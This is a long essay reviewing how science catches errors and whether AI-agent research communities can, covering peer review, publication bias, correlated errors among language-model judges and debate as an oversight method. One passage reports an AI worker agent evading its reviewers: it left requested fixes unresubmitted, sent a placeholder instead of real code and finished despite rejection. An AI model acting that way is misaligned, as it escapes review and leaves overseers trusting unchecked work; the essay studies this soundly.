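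A forecast of that quality is useful even though it doesn't identify specific errors. If half of a set of claims are true, and forecasters misjudge 25% of the true claims and 25% of the false ones, three quarters of the claims they accept will be true. The forecasters' accuracy is known only because other people later did the replications. SCORE also tested three automated forecasting methods, and none was consistently effective. The programme began in 2019, so this result is weak evidence about current language models.

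### Rereading, redoing and removing the motive

Peer review and forecasting both depend mostly on rereading, yet reviewers missed about 70% of the major errors in the *BMJ* papers, while forecasters were right about three times in four. A reviewer has to find the particular mistake, whereas a forecaster can do fairly well by noticing that a claim is surprising, the sample is small or the evidence is barely significant. Rereading therefore seems better suited to choosing which papers to check closely than to certifying that a paper has no errors.

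Redoing the work can expose errors that the paper doesn't reveal. Brodeur's auditors found coding errors by working through the code, and replication exposes flukes that even flawless code would reproduce. But SCORE found that its measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another, so a paper that passes one of these tests may well fail another. Redoing the work also takes much more effort, and the data wasn't available for most of the papers SCORE examined.

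Registered reports work mainly by removing the motive to err, or at least the reward for it. This prevents some errors, particularly the selective reporting that neither a reviewer nor a rerun is likely to detect. But the World Bank applicants had no such motive and still overlooked errors that gave the expected result. A researcher can guard against this by testing the code on invented data with a known answer before looking at the real result.

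This record gives less support to protocols based on discussion alone than the success of science might suggest. Much of the error-catching came from people rerunning something or collecting new data, which are partly outside checks. Registered reports are the best evidence that rules affect results, since the same kinds of researchers reported very different results once publication no longer depended on the outcome. But none of these studies tested several checks on the same errors, so the checks can't be ranked by their catch rates.

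## Where scientific institutions fail as a whole

Peer review and replication are ways to find mistakes that individual researchers made. But a field can fill up with false results even when every researcher in it is competent and honest, because of which hypotheses they test and which results journals publish. People who build research communities out of AI models borrow most of their rules from human science, so they may reproduce these failures too. They can also do things that no funder of human science can, such as record every experiment the community runs.

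### How many positive findings are true

A reviewer who makes few mistakes can still accept mostly bad papers if most submissions are bad. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied the same reasoning to experiments. Suppose a field tests *R* true hypotheses for every false one. A study detects a true effect with probability 1 − β, which is its statistical power, and wrongly confirms a false hypothesis with probability α, usually 5%. For every false hypothesis, the field then gets (1 − β)*R* true positive findings and α false ones on average. The share of positive findings that are true is

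(1 − β)*R* / [(1 − β)*R* + α].

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. With 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, they confirm 80 of the true hypotheses and 45 of the false ones. Only 64% of their positive findings are true, even though nobody has done anything wrong. Real studies often have much less power. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) combined 44 reviews of social and behavioural research from 1960 to 2011 and found an average power of 24% to detect small effects, with no sign of improvement. At that power, only 35% of the positive findings in this example would be true.

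Findings are much less reliable when the hypotheses being tested are unlikely to be true. In one of Ioannidis's examples, researchers test 100,000 gene variants, of which about ten affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power, they find six of the ten, but they also wrongly identify some 5,000 variants that have nothing to do with the disease.

Now suppose ten teams independently test each of the 1,000 hypotheses, with 80% power, and journals publish only positive results. Practically all of the 100 true hypotheses will get at least one positive paper. But each false hypothesis has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, chance of being confirmed by at least one team, so about 361 of the 900 false ones will get a positive paper too. Only 22% of the hypotheses with a positive paper are true.

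If journals published everything, readers would see about eight positive results out of ten for a typical true hypothesis, and usually one or none for a false one. If readers accepted only the hypotheses that at least half the teams confirmed, they would accept about 99 true ones and almost certainly no false ones. The experiments are the same whether journals publish everything or only some results, so publication alone determines whether ten teams are much worse than one or much better.

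The formula is sound, but the claim in the title of Ioannidis's paper depends on the numbers he put into the formula. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agree that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but object that his argument is partly circular because his model lets no study provide more than modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007), in his *Author's Reply*, answers that the chance of a finding being true ranges from 0.1% to 85% in his own examples, depending on the kind of study. Genetics gave some support to his pessimism: Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, cite a survey of 166 links between genes and diseases, each studied at least three times, of which only six replicated consistently.

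Research agents could make this worse, because they make it easy to test unlikely ideas and to test the same idea many times. One small call for proposals in the community that Asaria and colleagues run drew close to a hundred responses. They also cite a study in which about 95% of 4,000 research ideas from language models were duplicates. A thousand agents choosing freely may therefore resemble many teams testing the same few hypotheses.

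However, these agents usually run their experiments on shared machines, where a program can record every run, including those no agent writes up. Human science mostly relies on researchers to register their own studies, a practice that *How to Make More Published Research True* (Ioannidis, 2014) recommends for more fields. In the community of Asaria and colleagues, a lab also loses no research funds for a negative result. I expect designers to remove most publication bias this way, but somebody still has to notice when forty runs, described in different words, all tested the same hypothesis.

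### Rewarding output

Researchers can lower their false-positive rate by working more carefully, but careful work takes longer. Smaldino and McElreath built a simulation of what happens when success depends on the number of papers. It has 100 labs, and one in ten of the hypotheses they test is true. No lab cheats or tries to game the system. Each lab has a power *W* and a level of effort *e* between 1 and 100, which together give it a false-positive rate of

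*W* / [1 + (1 − *W*)*e*].

The labs start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, so their initial false-positive rate is 5%. Labs that put in more effort complete fewer studies. Journals publish positive results on new hypotheses but not negative ones. In every round, one lab closes and a new lab copies the methods of a successful one, with small random changes.

In the simulation, a careful lab with an effort of 75 starts a new study in 62.5% of rounds, while a hasty lab with an effort of 15 starts one in 76.5%. The hasty lab has a false-positive rate of 20% and gets far more positive results. Only 31% of its papers are true, compared with 64% for the careful lab, but it publishes about 2.5 times as many, so new labs tend to copy it. Effort therefore falls over the generations, even though nobody decides to lower standards.

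Smaldino and McElreath then made conditions very favourable to replication. Journals published every replication, and a lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times the credit the finding had earned. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly. Heavy penalties can make careful labs more successful on average. But some hasty labs escape a failed replication by luck, and new labs copy them because they have the longest publication lists.

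In *The natural selection of good science*, Stewart and Plotkin (2020) got a more hopeful result by assuming that effort also helps a lab choose its hypotheses, raising the chance that a hypothesis is true from 1% towards 25%. Careful labs then have more true effects to publish, and high standards can sustain themselves. When every lab got the better hypotheses without any effort, standards collapsed as before. Replication alone didn't prevent the collapse, but in some settings it was enough to sustain high standards once labs could also choose hypotheses well. Low effort remained a stable state throughout, so a community that starts out careless enough will stay that way.

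Both results come from simulations, and Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that real scientists also succeed through the quality of their work and the esteem of their peers. In an AI community, the designers decide which agents continue and whose methods spread, so they could keep the labs that do best on hidden problems with known answers rather than those that publish the most papers.

But any other measure of success would put the same kind of pressure on the agents, and selection among agents could go through many generations in the time a human lab takes to train one student. The models also bring habits from their training. If developers have rewarded a model for work that people approve of, as Bowkis and colleagues fear, a community's funding rules won't undo that.

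### When everyone hears the news at once

Sharing more results can do harm, though scientists generally assume that it helps. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) gives an example. Four medical researchers are comparing a new treatment with an old one whose success rate they already know. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, and each works on the treatment they think is better, so two of them test the new one. The new treatment is better, but by bad luck both experiments count slightly against it, with each result 1.5 times as likely if the new treatment is worse.

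All four researchers hear both results and update correctly. Their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%, so nobody tests the new treatment again, and working on the old one can't reveal the mistake. The chance of this happening is 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would still have been about 56%, and she would have run another experiment.

Zollman then simulated larger groups. When the scientists formed a ring and each saw only two neighbours' results, they settled on the better treatment more often than when everyone saw all the results, but they took much longer.

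Later work found that this advantage holds only under fairly narrow conditions. Zollman had made the two treatments almost equal. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) started from a version with success rates of 50% and 50.1%, then changed the numbers. With ten scientists each running 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. The ring also helped larger groups less. With 100 scientists and the original success rates, full sharing led to the right answer 99.12% of the time, after 20 rounds on average. The ring always led to the right answer, but it took 1,977 rounds.

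Having ten thousand agents protects a community only if enough of them have the resources to run the experiment. The lab that rebuilt the pipeline for the growth claim ran each method only three times, and few labs tested the claim at all. The simulated scientists also start with randomly different opinions, so in a large group somebody almost always begins by favouring the better treatment. But if a hundred copies of one model all begin by doubting that treatment, none of them will test it.

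Sharing too little can also mislead a group. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) describes people who take turns drawing three marbles from a bag and announcing which colour they think is more common. The fourth person draws two blue marbles and one red, but has already heard "red" three times. The sensible answer is "red", and everyone afterwards will reason the same way, so their draws never influence the group. Groups in laboratory experiments make roughly this mistake. They would do better if they announced their marbles as well as their conclusions.

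Sharing all the data can help in both examples, as long as people keep collecting evidence. In the marble game, everyone draws regardless of what they believe, so more sharing can only help. In medicine, people stop collecting evidence on a treatment when they lose interest in it. Rosenstock and colleagues therefore recommend sharing all the data while some researchers keep testing the less promising option, or while everyone waits for a minimum amount of evidence before giving up on it. In another simulation, *Better than Best*, groups whose members copied a better solution than their own outperformed groups whose members always copied the best one available.

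Designers can easily impose rules like these on agents. Asaria and colleagues already hold back results between periodic conferences, so that labs have time to try different approaches before learning which one is ahead. Most of their labs still ended up working on growth.

### The bacteria that nobody looked for

Medical researchers made a mistake of this kind about stomach ulcers. In the early twentieth century, some doctors reported bacteria in human stomachs and suspected that the bacteria caused disease. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, an American physician, examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no such bacteria, but the stain he used shows them poorly. Most researchers concluded that bacteria could not live in stomach acid, and studied the acid instead.

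Ordinary checks did little to expose the error. Anyone who repeated Palmer's study with the same stain would probably have got the same result. Trials correctly showed that acid-reducing drugs healed ulcers, though the ulcers often came back. Reviewers had learned the same theory as the people they reviewed. When the Greek doctor John Lykoudis treated ulcers with antibiotics, the authorities fined him.

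In 1979 Robin Warren, an Australian pathologist, used a silver stain to see the bacteria clearly, and he and Barry Marshall later grew them in a laboratory. A conference that accepted most submissions turned down one of their first papers. Trials eventually showed that killing the bacteria usually kept ulcers from returning, and the two won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

Zollman argues that doctors might have found the cause earlier if Palmer's result had spread more slowly, or if a few stubborn researchers had kept defending the bacterial theory. Someone still working on the theory would have had a reason to try a different stain, even though slower news would not have improved the one Palmer used.

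Designers can build in that kind of stubbornness by reserving part of the budget for unpopular theories. This would have helped with ulcers, because the right theory was already in the literature. It helps less when an assumption is so common that no agent thinks of the alternative. Models that have learned from the same textbooks may well share such assumptions.

### Good reasoners can make a bad group

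If stubborn researchers can help a community, what is good for a group may differ from what is good for its members. In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) proved that a method can be good for individuals but bad for a group, and the reverse. In their model, scientists repeatedly choose among options with uncertain results, such as treatments or theories to work on. A method is good if the chance of choosing the best option approaches certainty over time.

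A scientist who mostly uses whatever has worked best so far, but tries a random option with probability 1/*n* at step *n*, will eventually find the best option. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so she never permanently stops exploring. She could also explore less when she sees more evidence from other people, by raising 1/*n* to the power *x*/*y*, where *x* is the number of experiments she has seen, including her own, and *y* is the number she has done herself. If she works alone, *x* equals *y* and the probability is still 1/*n*.

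If two such scientists share every result, however, *x* is twice *y*, and each explores with probability 1/*n*². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is about 1.6, so each makes fewer than two random trials on average, however long they work. Each scientist's method works perfectly alone, but together each relies too much on the other, and they can easily settle on an inferior option forever.

In the opposite case, each scientist occasionally tries a favourite option and otherwise chooses the one with the best record so far. Alone, she can fail because she may never test the best option properly. But if every option is somebody's favourite, and results can pass from one scientist to another through the whole group, then every option is tested properly and everyone converges on the best.

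A group's success is not fully independent of how its members reason. If each member's method finds the best option regardless of what the others do, the group will find it too. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, also urge scepticism about claims that real groups succeed with irrational members. They think information cascades, a commonly cited example, make more sense as a form of cooperation.

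The second result supports the view that good protocols are enough for groups of limited models, since the group is reliable although none of its members would be reliable alone. But the stubborn scientists are less limited than they sound, because they record results accurately and give up a favourite when the evidence goes against it. Somebody in the group must also already favour the right answer. The theorem's guarantee holds only in the infinitely long run, not by any particular date. The first result is more useful in practice, as a warning to developers who test one agent alone and assume that a thousand copies will reason as well together.

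### Reputation and discredited results

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work. He called this the Matthew effect, after a line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. The credit brings grants and students, which lead to more credit.

A little early luck can have large effects when past grants help a lab win new ones. Suppose two equally good labs have one grant each, and each new grant goes to a lab with a probability equal to its share of the grants so far. In the long run, every split between them is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one lab ends up with more than 90% of the grants. If that lab is wrong about something, its critics will struggle to get funding. Ioannidis writes that prestigious researchers may also use peer review to suppress findings that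 refute their own.

Asaria and colleagues expect the Matthew effect to appear in their community as soon as reputation affects funding. Their design therefore includes a lottery among proposals near the funding line when reviewers can see reputations. Designers could also hide reputations altogether. In human science this would throw away useful information about who does good work, but it should do less harm in a community of copies of one model. The copies differ mainly in their instructions and what they remember, so a good reputation is more likely to reflect luck.

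Failed replications seem to have very little effect on how often the original studies are cited. In 2022 Paul von Hippel reported on 98 psychology articles that other researchers had tried to replicate. Compared with successful replications, failed ones reduced later citations by only 5% to 9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 3% of the papers that cited an original study also cited its replication. In 2021 Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy found that only 12% of citations made after a failed replication acknowledged the failure.

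Zollman describes a model that may explain part of this. In it, people pass on a failed replication only if they had already heard and believed the original claim, so the correction always reaches fewer people than the claim did.

Citing a paper without mentioning its failed replications looks like one of the easiest failures to remove from an AI community. A shared library can attach every replication result to the original paper, and a program can reject any citation that omits those results. But a model that read a discredited claim in hundreds of papers during training may assume it without citing anything, which leaves the program no citation to check.

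### Tuning the rules

The designers of an AI community can rerun a decade of science with twice as many risk-takers, which no human funder can do. Asaria and colleagues treat the mix of researchers, the make-up of review panels and the time between conferences as settings to vary and measure. The ability to run such experiments is probably the best reason to think AI institutions could eventually work better than the human ones they imitate.

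To choose between two sets of rules, though, designers have to know which one produced more true results. They can find out where a proof checker or benchmark is available, but elsewhere they need a substitute. Asaria and colleagues plan to calibrate language models on human reviews, use them to score their community's papers, and have people read the papers that score above a threshold. If designers keep whichever rules raise such scores, they will be selecting institutions much as the simulated journals selected labs, and may end up with rules that are good at producing papers reviewers like. They could guard against this by also testing each set of rules on papers with known errors, as Törnberg proposes.

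## Whether different models make the same mistakes

A second reviewer is useful only if it sometimes notices what the first one missed. Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters err independently, and the case for good protocols depends on something close to independence. If models trained on similar text make the same mistakes, a larger panel may look more certain without being right more often.

### What correlation does to a panel

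Count each vote as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The correlation *r* between two voters' errors is 0 if a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely, and 1 if they always err on the same questions. Suppose a panel has *n* voters with equal error rates and the same correlation between every pair. The variance of the panel's share of wrong votes is then 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times what it would be if the voters were independent. Dividing the size of the panel by this factor gives its effective size, the number of independent voters that would provide as much information:

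*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

With 100 voters and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent voters is 100/30.7, or about three. A million voters would hardly be better, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation, and that limit is 3.33 here.

The effective size alone doesn't determine how often the majority is right, which also depends on how errors are distributed across questions. Two panels could both have voters who are each wrong 20% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3. In the first, all the voters share an error on 7% of questions and err independently 14% of the time on the others. In the second, the voters are always right on 55% of questions and err independently 44% of the time on the rest. The first panel's majority will be wrong on 7% of questions however large the panel becomes. The second panel's majority is wrong about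 5% of the time with 101 voters and almost never with 1,001. For repeated samples from one model, *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) states the general rule that, as the number of samples grows, a vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one.

Suppose all members of the first panel make the same error on 5% of questions and err independently on 10% of the rest. Because of the shared errors, no panel size can bring the error rate below 5%. One member is wrong 14.5% of the time and a majority of 11 about 5.03% of the time, so a twelfth member would barely help. Unanimity isn't reassuring either, because all 11 members would agree on about 35% of questions, and 14% of those unanimous answers would be wrong.

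### How often models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong on the first leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

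Shared errors also affect review. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, wrong answers counted as correct if both models had given them. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the marking model.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so the vote missed a right answer that some model had given on about 14% of questions.

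*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-size formula to nine models from seven developers. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which gives an effective size of 2.18. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best member was right on 71.8%.

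All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong label. Unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with 36.9% when at least one model disagreed. Agreement was therefore evidence that an answer was right, but much weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent models would be.

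In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models by asking each to choose the better of two responses to a prompt. The table gives the results on 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark, with tied votes counted as wrong.

| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective size | Average member's accuracy | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% |
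| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 89% | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

Ignoring this correlation can make weak evidence look conclusive. If ten judges vote on 100 pairs, an analyst might wrongly treat the 1,000 votes as separate observations. When Hossain and colleagues did this with repeated samples from one part of the benchmark, 28% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference that disappeared when they counted each pair only once.

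### Whether stronger models agree more

Most of the evidence suggests that different models make the same mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy, because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. Kim, Garg and colleagues also found that accurate models agree more in their errors.

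*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) is a counter-example. On 62 tasks, it found an error correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, and an average of 0.90 among the weaker models.

Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of the usual pattern. Suppose 4% of a benchmark's two-option questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and several models each make real mistakes on 4% of questions, independently. Each model will score about 92%, but nearly all of them will be marked wrong on the mismarked questions. Their apparent errors will therefore have a correlation of about 0.46, not far below the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong labels had little effect on their panel of small open models, but small models make so many real mistakes that a few wrong labels hardly matter. *When LLMs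 Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), which found confident wrong answers shared by GPT-4.1 and Claude models in a small sample, also lists flawed questions as a possible cause.

Even if the higher correlation is real, it doesn't make strong models a worse choice. Going by the figures in the table, two of the small open models would both be wrong on about 16% of pairs, while two of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 would both be wrong on about 5%, because each makes fewer mistakes. The correlation mainly means that a second strong model adds little to the first.

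### Whether different developers help

Choosing models from different developers does little to reduce shared mistakes. On the smaller leaderboard that Kim, Garg and colleagues studied, two models from the same company agreed in their errors about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. On the larger leaderboard, the increases were 7 points for sharing a company and 5 for higher accuracy. Kohli found an average correlation of about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the correlation was 0.40 among Gemini models and 0.42 across providers.

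Models with different names can also be closely related. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models.

### How people compare

People seem to make less correlated errors than models, but the comparisons are rough. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, while the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. Working backwards through the formula gives correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.16 for people and 0.33 to 0.39 for models. However, the correct label was whatever most people chose, so this measure could not detect a mistake that most annotators shared.

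*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites earlier work that puts human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. But Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), which raises the correlation. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither had any particular misconception. A fair comparison with humans would need people's individual forecasts on the same questions.

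Spiro also found that human forecasts made before ChatGPT appeared were too high or too low on much the same subjects as the models' forecasts. This is weak evidence because it covers only five subject categories, but it suggests that models picked up some of their biases from human writing. If so, a human reviewer may miss some of the same errors as a panel of models.

These measurements come from annotators and forecasters and are harder to obtain for scientists. Reviewers in the 2014 NeurIPS experiment partly agreed about the quality of papers, but no one knows how often they were wrong when they agreed.

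### Similar hypotheses

A panel can also fail because none of its models proposes the right idea. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, 2026) gave 12 models from four providers the full text of 50 materials science papers and 52 biology papers. Each model proposed ten new hypotheses to extend each paper. The researchers then used a program to turn each hypothesis into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared the lists to measure how similar any two hypotheses were, on a scale where 1 is the closest match.

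In materials science, hypotheses from different providers had an average similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from one model. In biology, the figures were 0.69 and 0.76. Bisht and colleagues also estimated the number of distinct hypotheses in each set of ten. Asking ten models once each, instead of one model ten times, raised this number from 2.9 to 3.6 in materials science and from 2.6 to 3.1 in biology.

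Hypotheses that all have to extend the same paper will inevitably be somewhat similar. The experiment compared models only with one another, and ten scientists might also have produced fewer than ten distinct ideas. Still, a community that uses several models to get a wider choice of hypotheses should expect only a modest gain.

### Two reviewers with the same false objection

*CMIP-Forge* (Pantiukhin, Shapkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which shared error made the research worse. The system in the paper analyzes climate model results. A worker agent searches 6,581 papers, downloads climate data, and writes and runs the analysis code. It then sends its code, figures and summary statistics to two reviewer agents, which can accept the work, ask for changes or reject it.

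To guard against bad reviews, the designers ran one reviewer on Claude Opus and the other on a GPT model, because two copies of one model would have the same biases. They also told the reviewers to trust the measured output over their own assumptions, and told the worker to reject any criticism that contradicted the measured output, however authoritative it sounded.

Despite these precautions, the reviewers sometimes invented physical constraints that sounded plausible but were false. When both reviewers made the same false criticism, the worker deferred to them and introduced errors into correct code. Pantiukhin and colleagues consider this more dangerous than an ordinary coding error because it comes from the part of the system that was supposed to improve reliability. They don't identify the false constraints or report how often this happened.

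The worker's response would have made sense if the reviewers had been independent, but the worker had no way to know whether they were. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the code has a certain fault, and each reviewer reports the fault 70% of the time when it is there and 10% of the time when it isn't. If two independent reviewers report it, there is an 84% chance that the fault is real. If the second reviewer always makes the same judgement as the first, the chance is only 44%, and the worker would more likely than not be changing correct code.

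Review did help in another session, on El Niño. The worker had ranked climate models partly by whether their natural fluctuations happened at the same time as the real ones, but these simulations are not meant to reproduce that timing. After a reviewer objected, the worker switched to a measure that ignores timing.

The worker also sometimes bypassed the reviewers. In four of the seven studies, it acknowledged at least one request to change its code but never submitted the corrected version for another review. In a rainfall study, it sent the reviewers a placeholder instead of the real code. Both reviewers rejected it, but the worker finished anyway. The published figures came from a real analysis earlier in the session, but nobody had reviewed the code for that analysis.

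A smaller test suggests that harm from a single reviewer is less common. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes running an AI reviewer on 15 programs that already passed all their tests. The reviewer raised issues with eight of them, mostly missing tests, and most of the programs worked just as well after another agent responded to the issues.

### Mixed models and blind first judgements

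The best case for using different models comes from a study of 28 systematic reviews, which summarize all the research on a medical question. Reviewers have to screen thousands of abstracts for relevance. *Large language model-based multiagent collaboration for abstract screening toward automated systematic reviews* (Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade, 2026) tested three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on this task and compared three ways of combining their answers. The first was a vote that averaged the models' scores. In the second, each model saw the others' answers and could revise its own. In the third, a stronger Google model judged the answers.

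They measured how near the top of the ranking the relevant papers came, on a scale from 0 to 1. On 20 reviews of treatments, the vote scored 0.462 and the best single model scored 0.395. On eight reviews of diagnostic tests, the vote scored 0.341 and the best single model scored 0.271. The plain vote did best overall, although one method that used the stronger model scored slightly higher on this measure, at 0.463 and 0.352. That method saved less reading for the same coverage of relevant papers, and judging with the stronger model cost more than 14 times as much as voting.

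Akinseloyin and colleagues attribute the vote's success to the models' diversity. The correlations between the models' scores were only about 0.5, and they rose after the models read one another's answers. Voting after this exchange scored 0.456 and 0.328, slightly lower than voting without it. On the diagnostic reviews, the estimated saving in reading fell from 68% to 58%. These results support having each model record its judgement before seeing the others'. Choi and colleagues likewise found that discussion seldom improves on a plain vote.

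The diversity explanation is plausible, but the study didn't include a vote among several runs of one model, so it can't rule out that averaging alone produced part of the gain. Blind judgement keeps members from copying one another's errors, but it can't remove the errors they already share from training.

Diversity helps a panel most when its members are also accurate. If three models are each right 90% of the time but make identical mistakes, their majority vote is also right 90% of the time. One model at 90% and two at 80% reach 92.8% if their errors are independent. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) therefore advises against simply choosing the models with the best individual scores. But the extra models can be too weak. On RewardBench, adding five small models to the six frontier models raised the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but a panel of only GPT-5.6,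 Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%. On a second benchmark, about safe responses, the mixed panel of small and frontier models did best, with 71.3% against 68.0% for those three.

Which model reviews the other also matters. LeadDev's *Your AI coding agents might need an org chart* reports a test on 116 programming tasks. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed answers from Codex running GPT-5.5, the share of correct answers rose from 71.6% to 89.7%. When Codex reviewed Claude's answers, it fixed three failures but broke 13 correct solutions, lowering the share from 91.4% to 82.8%. Claude alone did better than either pair.

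Designers can choose which models to combine by measuring how differently they behave. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed pairs of answers from 38 models. Two texts share many patterns if compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one. After correcting for how often each character appears, they found that shared failure beyond chance was about half as high among the most different pairs of models as among the most similar ones (0.086 against 0.167). Differences in the meaning of the answers showed no such trend, which is a reason for caution in interpreting the similar hypotheses. The method needs no answer key, but the relationship between measured difference and shared failure is fairly weak.

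### Different information and tools

Giving copies of one model different instructions is easier than finding different models, but it seems to do little. When Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels and increased the randomness of the answers, the effective size stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. This sort of change may work better with people. According to *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), averaging one person's repeated estimates helps less than averaging different people's, but the gain is larger if the person reconsiders from a different premise.

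Better ways of counting votes don't solve the problem either. Kohli tried weighting the models by accuracy and estimating their error patterns, but the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and what independent voters would have achieved. Hossain and colleagues recommend using about 100 questions with trusted answers to find which errors the members share and which voting rule works best. This is a sensible precaution, but on eight sets of factual questions their procedure chose a plain majority every time.

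Giving members different evidence is more promising, because it can expose an error that all of them would otherwise make. In the panel with a shared error on 5% of questions, running a program that exposed half of those errors would cut the error rate to about 2.5%, which no number of extra voters could do. For disputes like the one over the correct climate code, Pantiukhin and colleagues suggest requiring reviewers to supply evidence that others can check, and adding an arbiter that runs small experiments to settle disagreements. They have not yet built either safeguard. The arbiter would also need to run experiments when the reviewers agree, because the worker changed correct code when they agreed.

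## Whether debate leads a weaker judge to the truth

Debate can expose even a mistake that most models share, if one opponent notices it and can convince the judge that it is a mistake. The judge can be much less capable than the debaters because it only has to settle the small point on which they finally disagree.

### Following one claim down

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can't count primes but can add and can check whether a single number is prime.

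Alice has to say how many primes each half of the range contains. She says there are four up to 8, which is true, and three from 9 to 16. If her total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and her opponent Bob picks 9–16. She divides that into two primes in 9–12 and one in 13–16, and Bob picks 9–12. She then says there is one in 9–10 and one in 11–12. Bob picks 9–10, and Alice claims that 9 is prime. The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, and Bob wins.

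This took four rounds. A range of about a million numbers takes 20 rounds, and a range of a trillion takes 40. If Alice had given the true counts, Bob would have lost no matter which halves he picked.

Arguments in ordinary language can narrow in the same way. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine one debater writing a large change to a program and the other reviewing it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The programmer traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library. The programmer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version, so the judge has to check only a version number.

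Irving and colleagues proved that, when both debaters play optimally, a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE. A polynomial-time judge is one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with memory that grows no faster than such a power, however long it takes. One such question is whether the first player can force a win at Go when the number of moves is limited. There are far too many possible games to list, but a program can explore them one at a time and reuse the same memory for each.

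Every question in PSPACE can be rewritten as a game in which Alice and Bob take turns until they reach a position that is easy to score. The answer is yes if Alice can win however Bob plays, so a judge who watches two perfect players learns the answer from one game.

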